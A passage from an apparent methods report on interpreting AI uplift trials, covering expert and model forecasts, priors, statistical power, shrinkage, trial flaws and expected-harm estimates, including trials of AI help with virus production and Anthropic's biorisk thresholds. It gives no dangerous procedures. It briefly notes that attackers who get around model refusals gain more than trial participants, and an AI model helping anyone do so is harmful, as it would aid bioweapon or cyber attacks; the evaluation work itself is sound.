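| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, but when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, this order held in more than 75% of the samples.

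The trial contradicts the forecast success rates more clearly than the forecast ratios. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was too high. But the interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62, so it includes the twofold gain their forecasts implied. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do, yet their implied ratio of 1.3 is the closest to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4. These implied ratios come from dividing one median by another, so they are only a rough guide to what each person believed. Still, it seems wise to ask experts separately for the control group's success rate and for the effect of AI, since an expert can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

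Forecasters in other fields are also too optimistic. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, though the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022), 640 behavioural scientists predicted no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse.

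Averaging probably explains much of the disagreement. Individual forecasts are noisy, but the noise largely cancels out when they are averaged. DellaVigna and Pope found in *Predicting experimental results* that the average of just five experts' forecasts was much more accurate than a single expert's. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasters share, so the evaluator should also adjust the average toward the results of comparable trials.

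Asking the most eminent expert doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors in DellaVigna and Pope's study, and DellaVigna and Vivalt found that expertise in a field did not improve accuracy. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. But some expertise does help. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues, 2026) found that 127 economists predicted the results of an education experiment far better than 6,200 German households did. People who ran nudges for a living also predicted the effect of government nudges much more accurately than other forecasters. Having seen the results of many trials may be more useful than knowing the subject.

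The way an evaluator asks for a forecast can also change it. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, found that people gave higher forecasts on a slider with a wider range. Asking forecasters to type a number avoids this.

AI models can now make such forecasts too. Vivalt gave six models the plans for recent studies, mostly randomized trials in economics, whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 SD on 862 effects from 21 papers. Its average squared error was 47% lower than if it had always predicted zero, and 39% lower than if it had predicted the average effect in the other papers. For five of the six models, the 80% prediction intervals contained 75% to 83% of the results. The models also gave wider intervals for the effects they predicted less accurately.

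An evaluator could easily collect forecasts from people or models before every trial, and the ranges could help in choosing the spread of a prior. The full sample of 36 papers includes several trials of AI products, but no paper tests whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks. Forecasts are therefore best used to check a prior built from comparable trials, especially when the planned trial is unlike any before it.

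### Is education a fair comparison?

Education and AI trials both measure what people can do, and researchers in both fields began with small studies and outcomes closely tied to the intervention. Both fields also have advocates who would welcome a particular result. In AI, these include AI companies and campaigners who warn that chatbots help terrorists.

As in earlier education research, stricter reviews of AI in education have found much smaller effects than early reviews did, and small trials have found larger effects than large ones.

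The gap between effects on close and distant outcomes also looks similar in AI trials and in education. On the three laboratory tasks hardest for participants, the control group's success rates ranged from 7% to 18%, and at those rates a 1.4-fold gain is roughly 0.2 to 0.25 SD. The effect on screen-based questions was three to four times as large. In education, effects on tests matched to the treatment are 2 to 4 times as large as those on broader tests. The match is encouraging, but two AI trials with different participants aren't enough to establish a rule.

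The comparison is weakest where an AI system can do the task itself. A teacher can raise a pupil's exam score only by changing what the pupil knows, which takes time. A chatbot can simply supply the answer. A rough model of the result is:

score with AI = n + a × (m − n)

A novice's expected score with AI is n + a(m − n), where n is the novice's score without AI, m is the model's score when it works alone, and a is the share of questions on which the novice adopts the model's answer. If novices score 10%, the model scores 60% and they adopt its answer half the time, they will score 35%. If a new model scores 90% and they adopt its answers at the same rate, they will score 50%, even if they have learned nothing. This calculation gives no reason to expect the effect to stay near 0.2 SD.

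The formula assumes that people adopt right and wrong answers equally often, though careful users should be able to adopt right answers more often. It is still useful for setting a prior for screen-based work, because running an AI benchmark takes much less time than a trial, and the evaluator then has to guess only how often people will follow the model's advice.

An AI trial can also be out of date within months, whereas a ten-year-old education trial can still describe a programme that schools use today.

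The discounts for study design transfer from education to AI better than the typical effect does, because small samples, unpublished failures and narrow tests can distort a trial of any treatment. The typical education effect of 0.03 to 0.10 SD is a sensible starting estimate only when people must eventually perform without AI, as in an exam. Using it to predict the screen-based biology results would have produced an error of about 0.7 SD.

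### How fast a prior ages

New models change some effects much faster than others. Experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI in early 2025. Those who returned for a second trial took 18% less time with AI, though that estimate is imprecise. Persuasive effects have changed less. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, and leading models in later experiments moved them by 12.9.

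Nobody has repeated the large laboratory trial with newer models, but there are reasons to expect a larger effect. Newer models give better advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that they cope much better with badly written questions, so the quality of their help should depend less on a novice's skill in asking. People may also get more from the same model as they learn to use it. METR points out that 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models find problems with the participants' experiments.

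The forecasters expected only slow change. After seeing the trial's results, they gave a median forecast of 7% for the AI group's success rate if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%, but an evaluator shouldn't mistake this agreement for precision, because even the 2025 rate could have been anywhere from 1% to 13%.

A prior can also go out of date as researchers publish more trials. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 causal studies of AI in schools in November, up from 20 in its March review, so an evaluator who set a prior in March would have missed more than half of them.

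One simple way to allow for ageing is to widen the prior each year:

new spread² = old spread² + v × years

For a ratio, the spread is that of its natural logarithm, so that doubling and halving count as equally large changes. The laboratory trial's pooled interval of 0.74 to 2.62 corresponds to a spread of 0.32. Setting v to 0.04 assumes that a year of new models typically changes the ratio by about 20% in either direction. After 18 months, the spread grows to 0.40, and the 80% range around a 1.4-fold effect widens from 0.9–2.1 to 0.8–2.3. This value of v is a judgement, and a higher one would suit programming.

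### Leaving room for a jump

Gradual widening doesn't allow for a sudden change. Correcting bad advice on one crucial step, for example, could multiply the success rate within a single release. A mixture prior handles this by combining two distributions:

prior = (1 − w) × ordinary distribution + w × jump distribution

The weight w is the probability that a jump has happened. For laboratory work with late-2026 models, the ordinary distribution could have a median of 1.4-fold and a spread of 0.40, as above. The jump distribution could have a spread of 0.50 and a median of 4-fold, similar to the gain on screen-based questions. A weight of 15% seems reasonable, since these models are about 18 months newer than those in the trial and already give better advice. For a repeat of the trial with the same models, a few percent would be enough.

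| True effect | Probability with the ordinary distribution alone | Probability with a 15% chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2-fold | 19% | 30% |
| At least 3-fold | 3% | 13% |
| At least 5-fold | 0.07% | 5% |

The mixture raises the median only from 1.4 to about 1.5, but it makes a fivefold effect about 70 times as likely. An evaluator who used the ordinary distribution alone would consider such an effect almost impossible and would probably attribute a real one to error.

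Real effects seem to have long tails. Vivalt found a long tail of large favourable results and a few papers that the models predicted very badly. If the newest model's errors had followed a bell curve with the same average squared error, the median error would have been about 0.10 SD, nearly twice the actual figure, so most forecasts were closer than a bell curve would suggest and a few were much further off. Asking the models to consider a mixture of scenarios did not consistently improve their forecasts. An evaluator should use a mixture to avoid ruling out rare large effects, but shouldn't expect it to give a better central guess.

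### Proposed priors

The table gives starting points for trials that begin around the end of 2026 with leading models. The values are this report's inferences from the trials in the fourth column, not published estimates.

| Outcome | Centre | 80% range | Main trials behind it | Revise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-based knowledge tasks | 0.8 SD | 0.2 to 1.5 SD | Zhang and colleagues; planning trials in Anthropic's system cards | 6 months |
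| Long physical work | 1.5-fold | 0.9- to 3.5-fold | Hong and colleagues; Romero-Severson and colleagues | 6 months |
| Opinion on a policy, at once | 11 pp | 7 to 15 pp | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025 and 2026); Chen and colleagues | 1 year |
| The same opinion, 6 to 12 months later | 2 pp | 0 to 4 pp | Ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues | 1 year |
| Low-cost actions | 14 pp | 4 to 22 pp | Petition and donation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | 1 year |
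| Unaided learning | 0.15 SD | −0.10 to 0.40 SD | Trials pooled by Contractor and Reyes; Li and colleagues; Google's trial in Sierra Leone | 1 year |
| Time on professional tasks | 20% less | 50% less to 5% more | Becker and colleagues; METR's second developer trial; field studies of programmers | 6 months |

*The control group has the internet but no AI for knowledge tasks and physical work, a neutral chat for opinions and actions, and ordinary study or work without AI for the last two rows.*

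An effect of 0.8 SD on a knowledge task would raise a success rate from 5% to about 18%, or from 40% to about 74%. The lower end of the range for knowledge tasks allows for longer projects, such as the six-part design problem on which AI gave no clear benefit. The prior for physical work is the mixture above, and it applies to a typical laboratory task that takes days or weeks. A job with several such tasks needs a wider range, because small gains at each step can multiply.

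The ranges for opinions and actions apply to single conversations in which an AI tries to persuade paid participants. They provide little evidence about the effects of an ordinary chatbot, or of a campaign that has to find its own audience. The ranges for actions refer to the share of people who sign a petition, or the share of a small bonus that they give away.

The range for unaided learning includes losses because students can rely on AI while they practise. *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a 2026 OECD report finding that students' gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access to AI. The range for professional tasks extends further toward savings because the newest tools are more capable than those in the trials, and because developers withheld some of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

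The rows for physical work and low-cost actions are the least certain, because one trial supplies nearly all the evidence on physical work and a single group of researchers ran all the experiments on low-cost actions. The evidence on professional tasks comes almost entirely from software, so an evaluator who studies lawyers or nurses should use a wider range.

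## How far should one trial's result be believed?

A trial's result may be far from the prior because the true effect is surprising, because of chance, or because the trial was flawed. Chance is the easiest of these to deal with, because an evaluator can calculate how large an error it is likely to produce.

### What a trial can detect

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For an effect in SD, measured in two equal groups of n people, it is about √(2 ÷ n). An estimate is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. As Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, explain, a trial has an 80% chance of a significant result when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors. The chance of a significant result is called the trial's power. This gives:

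minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

With 55 people per group, the standard error is 0.19 SD and the minimum detectable effect is 0.53 SD. By the same formula, the number of people needed per group is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect in SD, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| True effect | People per group, usual threshold (p < 0.05) | People per group, strict threshold (p < 0.005) |
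|---|---|---|
| 0.80 SD | 25 | 42 |
| 0.50 SD | 63 | 107 |
| 0.30 SD | 170 | 300 |
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 670 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 2,660 |

*Each trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect.*

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and only three had more than 1,000. Most could detect an effect as large as the one on screen-based biology questions, but not one as small as the typical effect of an education programme.

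Kelly and colleagues, whose paper sets out 33 guidelines for AI trials, recommend the strict threshold for new claims about AI. When there are no earlier results, they suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD, which is too optimistic for some outcomes. If AI raises students' unaided test scores by 0.15 SD, a trial that follows this advice with 300 students per group has about a one-in-six chance of detecting the effect.

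When a trial measures success rates, its power also depends on how many people succeed without AI. Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. That difference amounts to roughly a tripling of the odds of success, and about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting it. But only 6.6% of the internet group finished. The team calculates that, at that rate, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

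With about 77 people per group and a 6.6% success rate without AI, the trial could reliably detect only a rise to roughly 20% with the one-sided test that the team used, which looks only for a benefit, or roughly 22% with the usual two-sided test. If AI had really doubled the success rate to 13%, the trial would have missed it about 60% of the time. Reliably detecting a doubling with a one-sided test would take about 250 people per group.

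Finding out who benefits requires even larger trials. Kelly and colleagues note that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on cell culture depended on reasoning ability or on experience with biology or AI, but their trial could easily have missed such differences.

### Why significant results from small trials are too large

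Low power makes trials miss real effects and inflates the estimates of those they detect. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 SD and the standard error is 0.19 SD. An estimate has to reach 0.37 SD to be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction is at least 3.7 times the true effect.

Gelman and Carlin define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of statistically significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. The table shows this ratio for a trial with 55 people per group.

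| True effect | Chance of a significant result | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 8% | 4.6 |
| 0.20 SD | 18% | 2.4 |
| 0.40 SD | 55% | 1.3 |
| 0.53 SD | 80% | 1.1 |
| 0.80 SD | 99% | 1.0 |

When the true effect is 0.10 SD, about 8% of the significant results even point in the wrong direction.

How far one trial's result should be believed depends on the size of its sample relative to the effect. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48%. The difference was statistically significant, but other research on the sex ratio at birth suggests that true differences are usually around one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this survey would be about eight times too large on average and would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

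An experiment with 919 visits to a website found that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements raised the share of visitors who clicked by 55%, from 7.2% to 11.2%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, tested this again in three experiments, each with about 2 to 3 million users. The increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant. Reliably detecting even a 2% increase would have taken more than 500,000 users per version.

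Comparing the result with a prior would have exposed the problem. Before the new results came in, Kohavi and colleagues asked 87 people experienced in such experiments to predict the effect. The median prediction was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%.

*Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (Lakens, 2025) argues that simpler ideas teach the same lesson as the exaggeration ratio, such as the smallest estimate that could be significant (0.37 SD in the example). Gelman replied that the ratio is useful for understanding what happens when researchers select results by significance, which Gelman rarely does in applied work. The smallest significant estimate has a practical advantage for evaluators, because they can calculate it without guessing the true effect.

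Neither number can be used to correct a particular result. An evaluator who sees an estimate of 0.80 SD shouldn't divide it by 4.6, because an estimate that high is evidence that the true effect is larger than 0.10 SD.

The strict threshold that Kelly and colleagues recommend cuts the rate of false positives from 5% to 0.5% when AI has no effect, but significant results then exaggerate real effects more. With 55 people per group, the smallest significant estimate rises from 0.37 to 0.54 SD. The strict threshold also makes real dangers easier to miss, since the laboratory trial could reliably have detected only a rise to at least about 28%.

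A strict threshold is sensible when a company claims that its product helps people, but in a trial of whether a model is dangerous, a result that misses the threshold is not evidence of safety. Kelly and colleagues also suggest equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. If AI has no effect, a trial needs about 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 0.50 SD, and about 310 per group to have the same chance of ruling out a gain of 0.20 SD.

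### Combining the estimate with the prior

Shrinkage replaces the choice between believing a result and dismissing it with a weighted average. Let θ be the true effect, m the centre of the prior and τ its spread, y the trial's estimate and s its standard error. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of each value of θ is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of getting the estimate y if that value were true. If both follow bell curves, the product is proportional to:

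exp[−(θ − m)² ÷ 2τ² − (y − θ)² ÷ 2s²]

Expanding the squares and collecting the terms that contain θ gives another bell curve, with this centre and variance:

updated estimate = m + w × (y − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

updated variance = 1 ÷ (1/τ² + 1/s²)

The weight w is how far the evaluator should move from the prior toward the trial's result, as a share of the gap between them. It is close to 1 when the trial is precise and close to 0 when it is noisy. Medical statisticians use the same formula. *Consistency assessment and regional sample size calculation for MRCTs under random effects* (2025), for example, uses it to move a treatment's estimated effect in one region of the world toward its effect across all regions.

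Suppose the prior has a mean of 0.2 SD and a spread of 0.2 SD, so its variance is 0.04, and a trial reports an effect of 0.8 SD. With 20 people per group, the variance of the trial's estimate is 0.10. The trial's result then gets a weight of 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.10), or 0.29, and the updated estimate is 0.2 + 0.29 × (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.37 SD, with a 95% range of 0.04 to 0.70 SD. With 200 people per group, the variance falls to 0.01 and the weight rises to 0.8, so the updated estimate is 0.68 SD, with a 95% range of 0.50 to 0.86 SD.

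The university planning a trial of an AI tutor could apply the same formula. Its prior was centred on 0.15 SD with a spread of 0.20 SD. If 110 students took part and the estimate was 0.45 SD, the university should expect a true effect of about 0.31 SD. For a ratio such as "twofold uplift", the calculation uses the natural logarithm of the ratio.

### Priors from thousands of trials

Medicine has enough trials to estimate a prior from data. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the main results of 23,747 trials from the Cochrane database of health care reviews. They divided each estimate by its standard error. Each ratio is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random noise with a variance of 1, so subtracting 1 from the variance of the ratios shows how much the true effects vary. They fitted a mixture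 of four bell curves to the ratios and subtracted 1 from the variance of each curve.

The median trial had only a 13% chance of detecting the true effect of its treatment (its "power"), although researchers usually plan for 80% or 90%. Most treatments help less than the researchers hoped, so the low figure doesn't mean that they calculated wrongly. At 13% power, statistically significant results are on average 2.9 times the true effect. Across the whole collection of trials, an estimate that is only just significant is typically 1.7 times the true effect.

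The fitted mixture implies cutting a just-significant estimate by about 37% and an estimate four standard errors from zero by about 20%. The right cut also depends on which trials count as similar. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) applies the same approach to 178 late-stage trials that compared a treatment with a placebo. Treatments that reach this stage have usually done well in earlier trials, and a just-significant estimate from these trials needs a cut of only about 13%.

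Missing results can distort such priors. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) describes a method that corrects for selective reporting. When applied to nearly the same Cochrane data, the method used only 6,119 of 23,551 results and typically gave much wider intervals.

AI trials are too few and too varied for an evaluator to estimate a prior this way, but the medical collection is still a useful check. van Zwet and colleagues suggest using its estimate of the chance of success as a lower bound if there are good reasons for optimism about a treatment, and as an upper bound if there are reasons for pessimism.

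### When the prior is wide or has heavy tails

Taking a trial's estimate at face value, without a prior, amounts to assuming that enormous effects are as likely as small ones. For an evaluator who distrusts priors, a wide prior is a more moderate choice. A heavy-tailed prior puts most of the probability on small effects but gives very large ones more probability than a bell curve does.

The table compares three priors, all centred on 0.2 SD. The narrow one has a spread of 0.2 SD and the wide one 0.5 SD. The heavy-tailed one gives 90% of its weight to a spread of 0.2 SD and 10% to a spread of 0.8 SD.

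| Trial result | Narrow prior | Wide prior | Heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 SD, 20 people per group | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 0.80 SD, 20 people per group | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| 1.50 SD, 20 people per group | 0.57 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 0.80 SD, 200 people per group | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

*The last three columns show the updated estimate in SD.*

The heavy-tailed prior shrinks a modest result about as much as the narrow prior does, but it shrinks the most extreme result even less than the wide prior does. If very large effects occasionally occur, an estimate of 1.50 SD is more likely to come from one of them than from a very large chance error.

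In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) found that most tested changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine did very little, while a few successes accounted for a large share of the total gains. The shape of the prior therefore matters as much as its centre, and an evaluator who wrongly assumes a bell curve can badly underestimate those few large successes.

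If all three priors in the table give similar answers, as they do for the trial with 200 people per group, the choice of prior matters little. If the answers differ as much as they do for 1.50 SD in a small trial, the trial hasn't settled the question and the evaluator needs more data.

### Can a sceptical prior hide a real danger?

An evaluator with the narrow prior will underestimate a large effect for a while. Suppose a new model improves performance on a dangerous task by 0.8 SD. Trials with 20 people per group would find 0.8 SD on average, and the evaluator would lower that result to 0.37 SD. Even four such trials together would raise the estimate only to 0.57 SD.

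It is also possible to shrink a trial's estimate too little. According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021), the statisticians Pocock and Hughes warned that an overoptimistic prior leads to little or no shrinkage. In their view, shrinkage works best when a realist chooses the prior.

One answer to the objection is that shrinkage pulls estimates toward the prior's centre, not toward zero, so it also guards against false reassurance. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group was 0.79 times as likely as the internet group to finish the core tasks. Suppose an evaluator's prior had been centred on the twofold gain that superforecasters expected, with a spread of 0.5 on the log scale. The updated estimate would have been about a 1.4-fold gain.

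The evaluator should report the probability of a dangerous effect as well as the central estimate. After the trial with 20 people per group, the narrow prior gives a central estimate of only 0.37 SD, but the probability that the true effect exceeds 0.5 SD rises from 7% to 22%. That may be enough to justify precautions or a larger trial. The strength of evidence needed depends on how burdensome the action would be. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that if adopting a change to the search engine cost nothing, the company should adopt it even when the estimate is only half a standard error above zero.

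The most useful protection is a prior that allows for a sudden jump. Suppose a new laboratory trial reports a fourfold gain, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 10.7. The ordinary prior for physical work, which has a median of 1.4-fold and a spread of 0.40, shrinks this result to 2.1-fold. The mixture prior, which assigns a 15% chance to a jump centred on fourfold, shrinks it only to about 2.7-fold.

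| After the fourfold result | Ordinary prior | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|
| Updated estimate | 2.1-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Probability that a jump has happened | not considered | 38% |
| Probability of at least a threefold effect | 13% | 38% |

If a larger trial then found the same gain with an interval from 2.7 to 5.9, its result alone would move the estimate under the mixture prior to about 3.8-fold. A sceptical evaluator would accept the danger within one or two trials. This works only if the evaluator sets the 15% weight before seeing the result, because afterwards they could easily choose a weight that gives the answer they prefer.

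### Flaws that make AI look less useful

Shrinkage deals with chance but assumes the trial measured what it was meant to. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, rounded the corners of its donation box and estimated an effect of −15%. Staff thought this was implausibly large, and an outside statistician found a bug that had distorted the split between the two groups. An evaluator who gets a very surprising result should look for such an error before doing any statistics.

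Most flaws in a trial are harder to find than a bug. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts, who described many such flaws. The study did not measure how large the resulting errors are, and only one of the experts worked at an AI company.

Several of these flaws make AI look less useful than it would be to a determined user. One expert said a complete novice may show little benefit from AI but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. In the laboratory trial, some people in the AI group barely used the models, despite having been trained. Participants also had only eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

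Refusals can have a similar effect. One expert running a cybersecurity study saw a model begin to refuse many more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. If the refusals begin halfway through a trial, the result is an average over two different treatments. An attacker who can get around the refusals, or who uses a model without them, would benefit more than the participants did.

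Updates can also make a model more helpful. In the laboratory trial, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. Everyone in the group got them at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair, but the trial measured the effect of access to a changing set of models rather than any single one.

If people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured effect shrinks. One expert pointed out that anyone can open a chatbot, whereas people in a drug trial usually can't get the drug on their own. If 30% of the control group used AI as much as the AI group did, the measured effect would be 30% too small. The problem seems to have been minor in the laboratory trial, where the team blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and network. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions.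 If the benefit is proportional to use, this would have reduced the measured effect by about 1%.

Paying people to succeed makes them behave more like real attackers, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. The experts suggested blocking websites, keeping the groups apart so that they can't share advice, and letting people admit at the end that they used AI without losing their pay.

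There may also be several ways to carry out an attack, and a trial can usually test only one. If AI doesn't help with that one, it may still help with another.

### Flaws that make AI look more useful

Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect the result. The AI group may try harder because the tool is exciting, while the control group may be disappointed not to have it. Kelly and colleagues recommend recording how long people actively work and giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off. In the laboratory trial, both groups reported similar effort and frustration, which suggests that their motivation did not differ much.

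Easy scoring can also favour AI. Kelly and colleagues warn that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy text without making people more capable. Planning trials seem especially vulnerable because graders read what participants write. Graders should not know which group a plan came from, and researchers should check that graders agree. But long, polished answers may still reveal the AI group, and graders may reward style even when they don't know the group. A physical outcome, such as virus production in Hong and colleagues' trial, is safer. The team lowered the standard for success to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the results knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either group.

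A trial's result also depends on who takes part. Half the people in the laboratory trial studied biology or a related subject, so they may have benefited more from AI than the general public would. Another team wanted to study lawyers but could afford only law students. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, and the students or professionals who stand in for them have different motives and skills, which can bias a result in either direction.

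Unpublished results are another problem. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably never appear, because of security or commercial concerns. In education, the missing results are usually disappointing ones, but AI safety researchers may withhold a result because it is alarming, so the published trials could understate the danger. Published reports also leave out important details. One expert complained that AI companies' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week.

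| Flaw | Likely error in the measured benefit of AI | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Participants use AI poorly | Too low for skilled users | Measure AI skill beforehand and provide more training |
| The trial ends too soon | Too low for patient users | Record progress through each step |
| The model changes or refuses | Usually too low for attackers | Fix the version and count refusals |
| Control group uses AI | Too low | Block AI tools and offer an amnesty |
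| Groups share advice | Usually too low | Use separate rooms or schedules |
| AI group is more motivated | Too high | Record effort and match the interfaces |
| Scoring rewards polished text | Too high | Use blind graders or a physical outcome |
| Participants are unusually able | Usually too high for the public | Describe them and test other groups |

### Adding bias to the calculation

These errors partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. If the evaluator knows the likely direction of the error, the simplest approach is to adjust the estimate before shrinking it. If not, the evaluator can treat the error as extra noise by adding its variance to the variance from chance.

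The earlier trial had 200 people per group and an estimate of 0.8 SD. If its flaws could plausibly shift the result by about 0.15 SD in either direction, the total variance rises from 0.01 to 0.0325, and the updated estimate falls from 0.68 SD to 0.53 SD. The 0.15 SD is only a guess, but leaving it out would mean assuming that the trial has no flaws.

Running several different trials can reduce this part of the uncertainty in a way that adding participants to one trial can't. Paskov and colleagues advise basing policy on several studies with different methods. Suppose four teams each ran a trial with 50 people per group, keeping the total at 400 participants, and their errors were unrelated. If the four results averaged 0.8 SD, the updated estimate would be 0.63 SD rather than 0.53 SD.

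The four teams would have to publish every result, since publishing only the significant ones would exaggerate the effect again. Replication also matters because first results are often too high. Kelly and colleagues cite a large review of the social and behavioural sciences in which effects in replications were typically less than half the size of the originals.

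## Which results should count as alarming?

A result is surprising if it is far from the prior, and dangerous if an effect of that size would do a lot of harm. A result can be one without the other. An AI tutor that raised unaided exam scores by 0.8 SD would astonish education researchers but endanger nobody. If AI made trained virologists 1.4 times as likely to produce a dangerous virus, few people would be surprised, because the ratio would match the laboratory trial's estimate for novices, but many people could die.

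### From an effect to expected harm

An evaluator can estimate the danger by multiplying three quantities:

expected added harm = attempts × (p₁ − p₀) × harm per success

Here p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI, and a trial estimates only the difference between them. The table shows three invented cases with 1,000 attempts each.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Added successes |
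|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 1.4 | 20 |
| 5% | 20% | 4 | 150 |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 4 | 0.3 |

The last two rows both show a fourfold uplift, but the first of the two adds 500 times as many successes as the second, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of danger.

The harm per success can reverse the ranking. If each success in the first row is a fraud that costs $10,000, the 20 extra successes cost $200,000. If each success in the last row is an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, the 0.3 extra successes mean 30,000 expected deaths. With only 10 attempts instead of 1,000, there would still be 300 expected deaths.

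AI can also change the number of attempts, which a trial can't measure because the researchers recruit the participants. Suppose 1,000 people would try without AI, and AI raises the success rate from 5% to 7% and encourages 500 more people to try. Successes then rise from 50 to 105, so AI adds 55 successes, rather than the 20 it would add if the number of people trying stayed the same.

Different groups of attackers need separate calculations. If 300 novices attempt an attack and AI raises each one's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.04%, it adds 0.09 expected successes. If two specialists attempt one and AI raises each one's chance from 10% to 20%, it adds 0.2. The added danger from the specialists is more than twice as large, although there are far fewer of them and AI only doubles their chance of success while quadrupling the novices'.

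Nobody knows the number of attempts or the harm per success with any precision, and a guess at either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation is still useful for comparing results and finding which assumption a conclusion depends on.

### Small shifts in close elections

A lasting persuasive effect of a fraction of a percentage point can matter in a close enough election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million, a margin of 0.009 percentage points. The chatbot advertising campaign projected earlier would leave about 0.04% of its audience persuaded after five weeks, or 2,400 people among 6 million voters. However, votes for candidates would be harder to change than the policy opinions in that projection.

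Few elections are close enough for a small shift in votes to change the winner. Suppose the margin in a race is equally likely to fall anywhere between a 10-point defeat and a 10-point win. If a campaign gets 0.1% of voters to switch to its side, the margin changes by 0.2 points, so the winner changes in 1% of races (0.2 ÷ 20). A campaign that did the same in 400 legislative districts would win about four extra seats. The number of races a campaign can reach matters as much as the size of the shift. Only the part of the effect that lasts until election day counts.

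### The ratios Anthropic chose in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. OpenAI's 2024 study apparently did not count.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that a gain of fivefold or more on a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon would create significant additional risk, while a gain of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable. The control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. This was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

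That caution was justified, because the trial had only 8 to 10 people per group. If the "± 13%" that Anthropic gives for both scores is a standard deviation, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. No model could have reached the upper limit of fivefold, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have given a ratio of 4. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant the difference between the two scores.

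For the written virology task in its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic preregistered that either a gain of more than twofold or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 would be an important warning. The AI group's gain was 1.97-fold, about one percentage point short of the twofold limit, and the group averaged 5.8 critical failures.

A difference that small could easily arise by chance in a trial of this kind. If a model's true effect were exactly twofold, the estimate would fall below the limit about half the time. Anthropic also called both limits highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol useless. The later trial of Claude Mythos Preview gave a ratio of 1.7, so a rule based only on the ratio would have made the newer model look safer.

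### From ratios to descriptions

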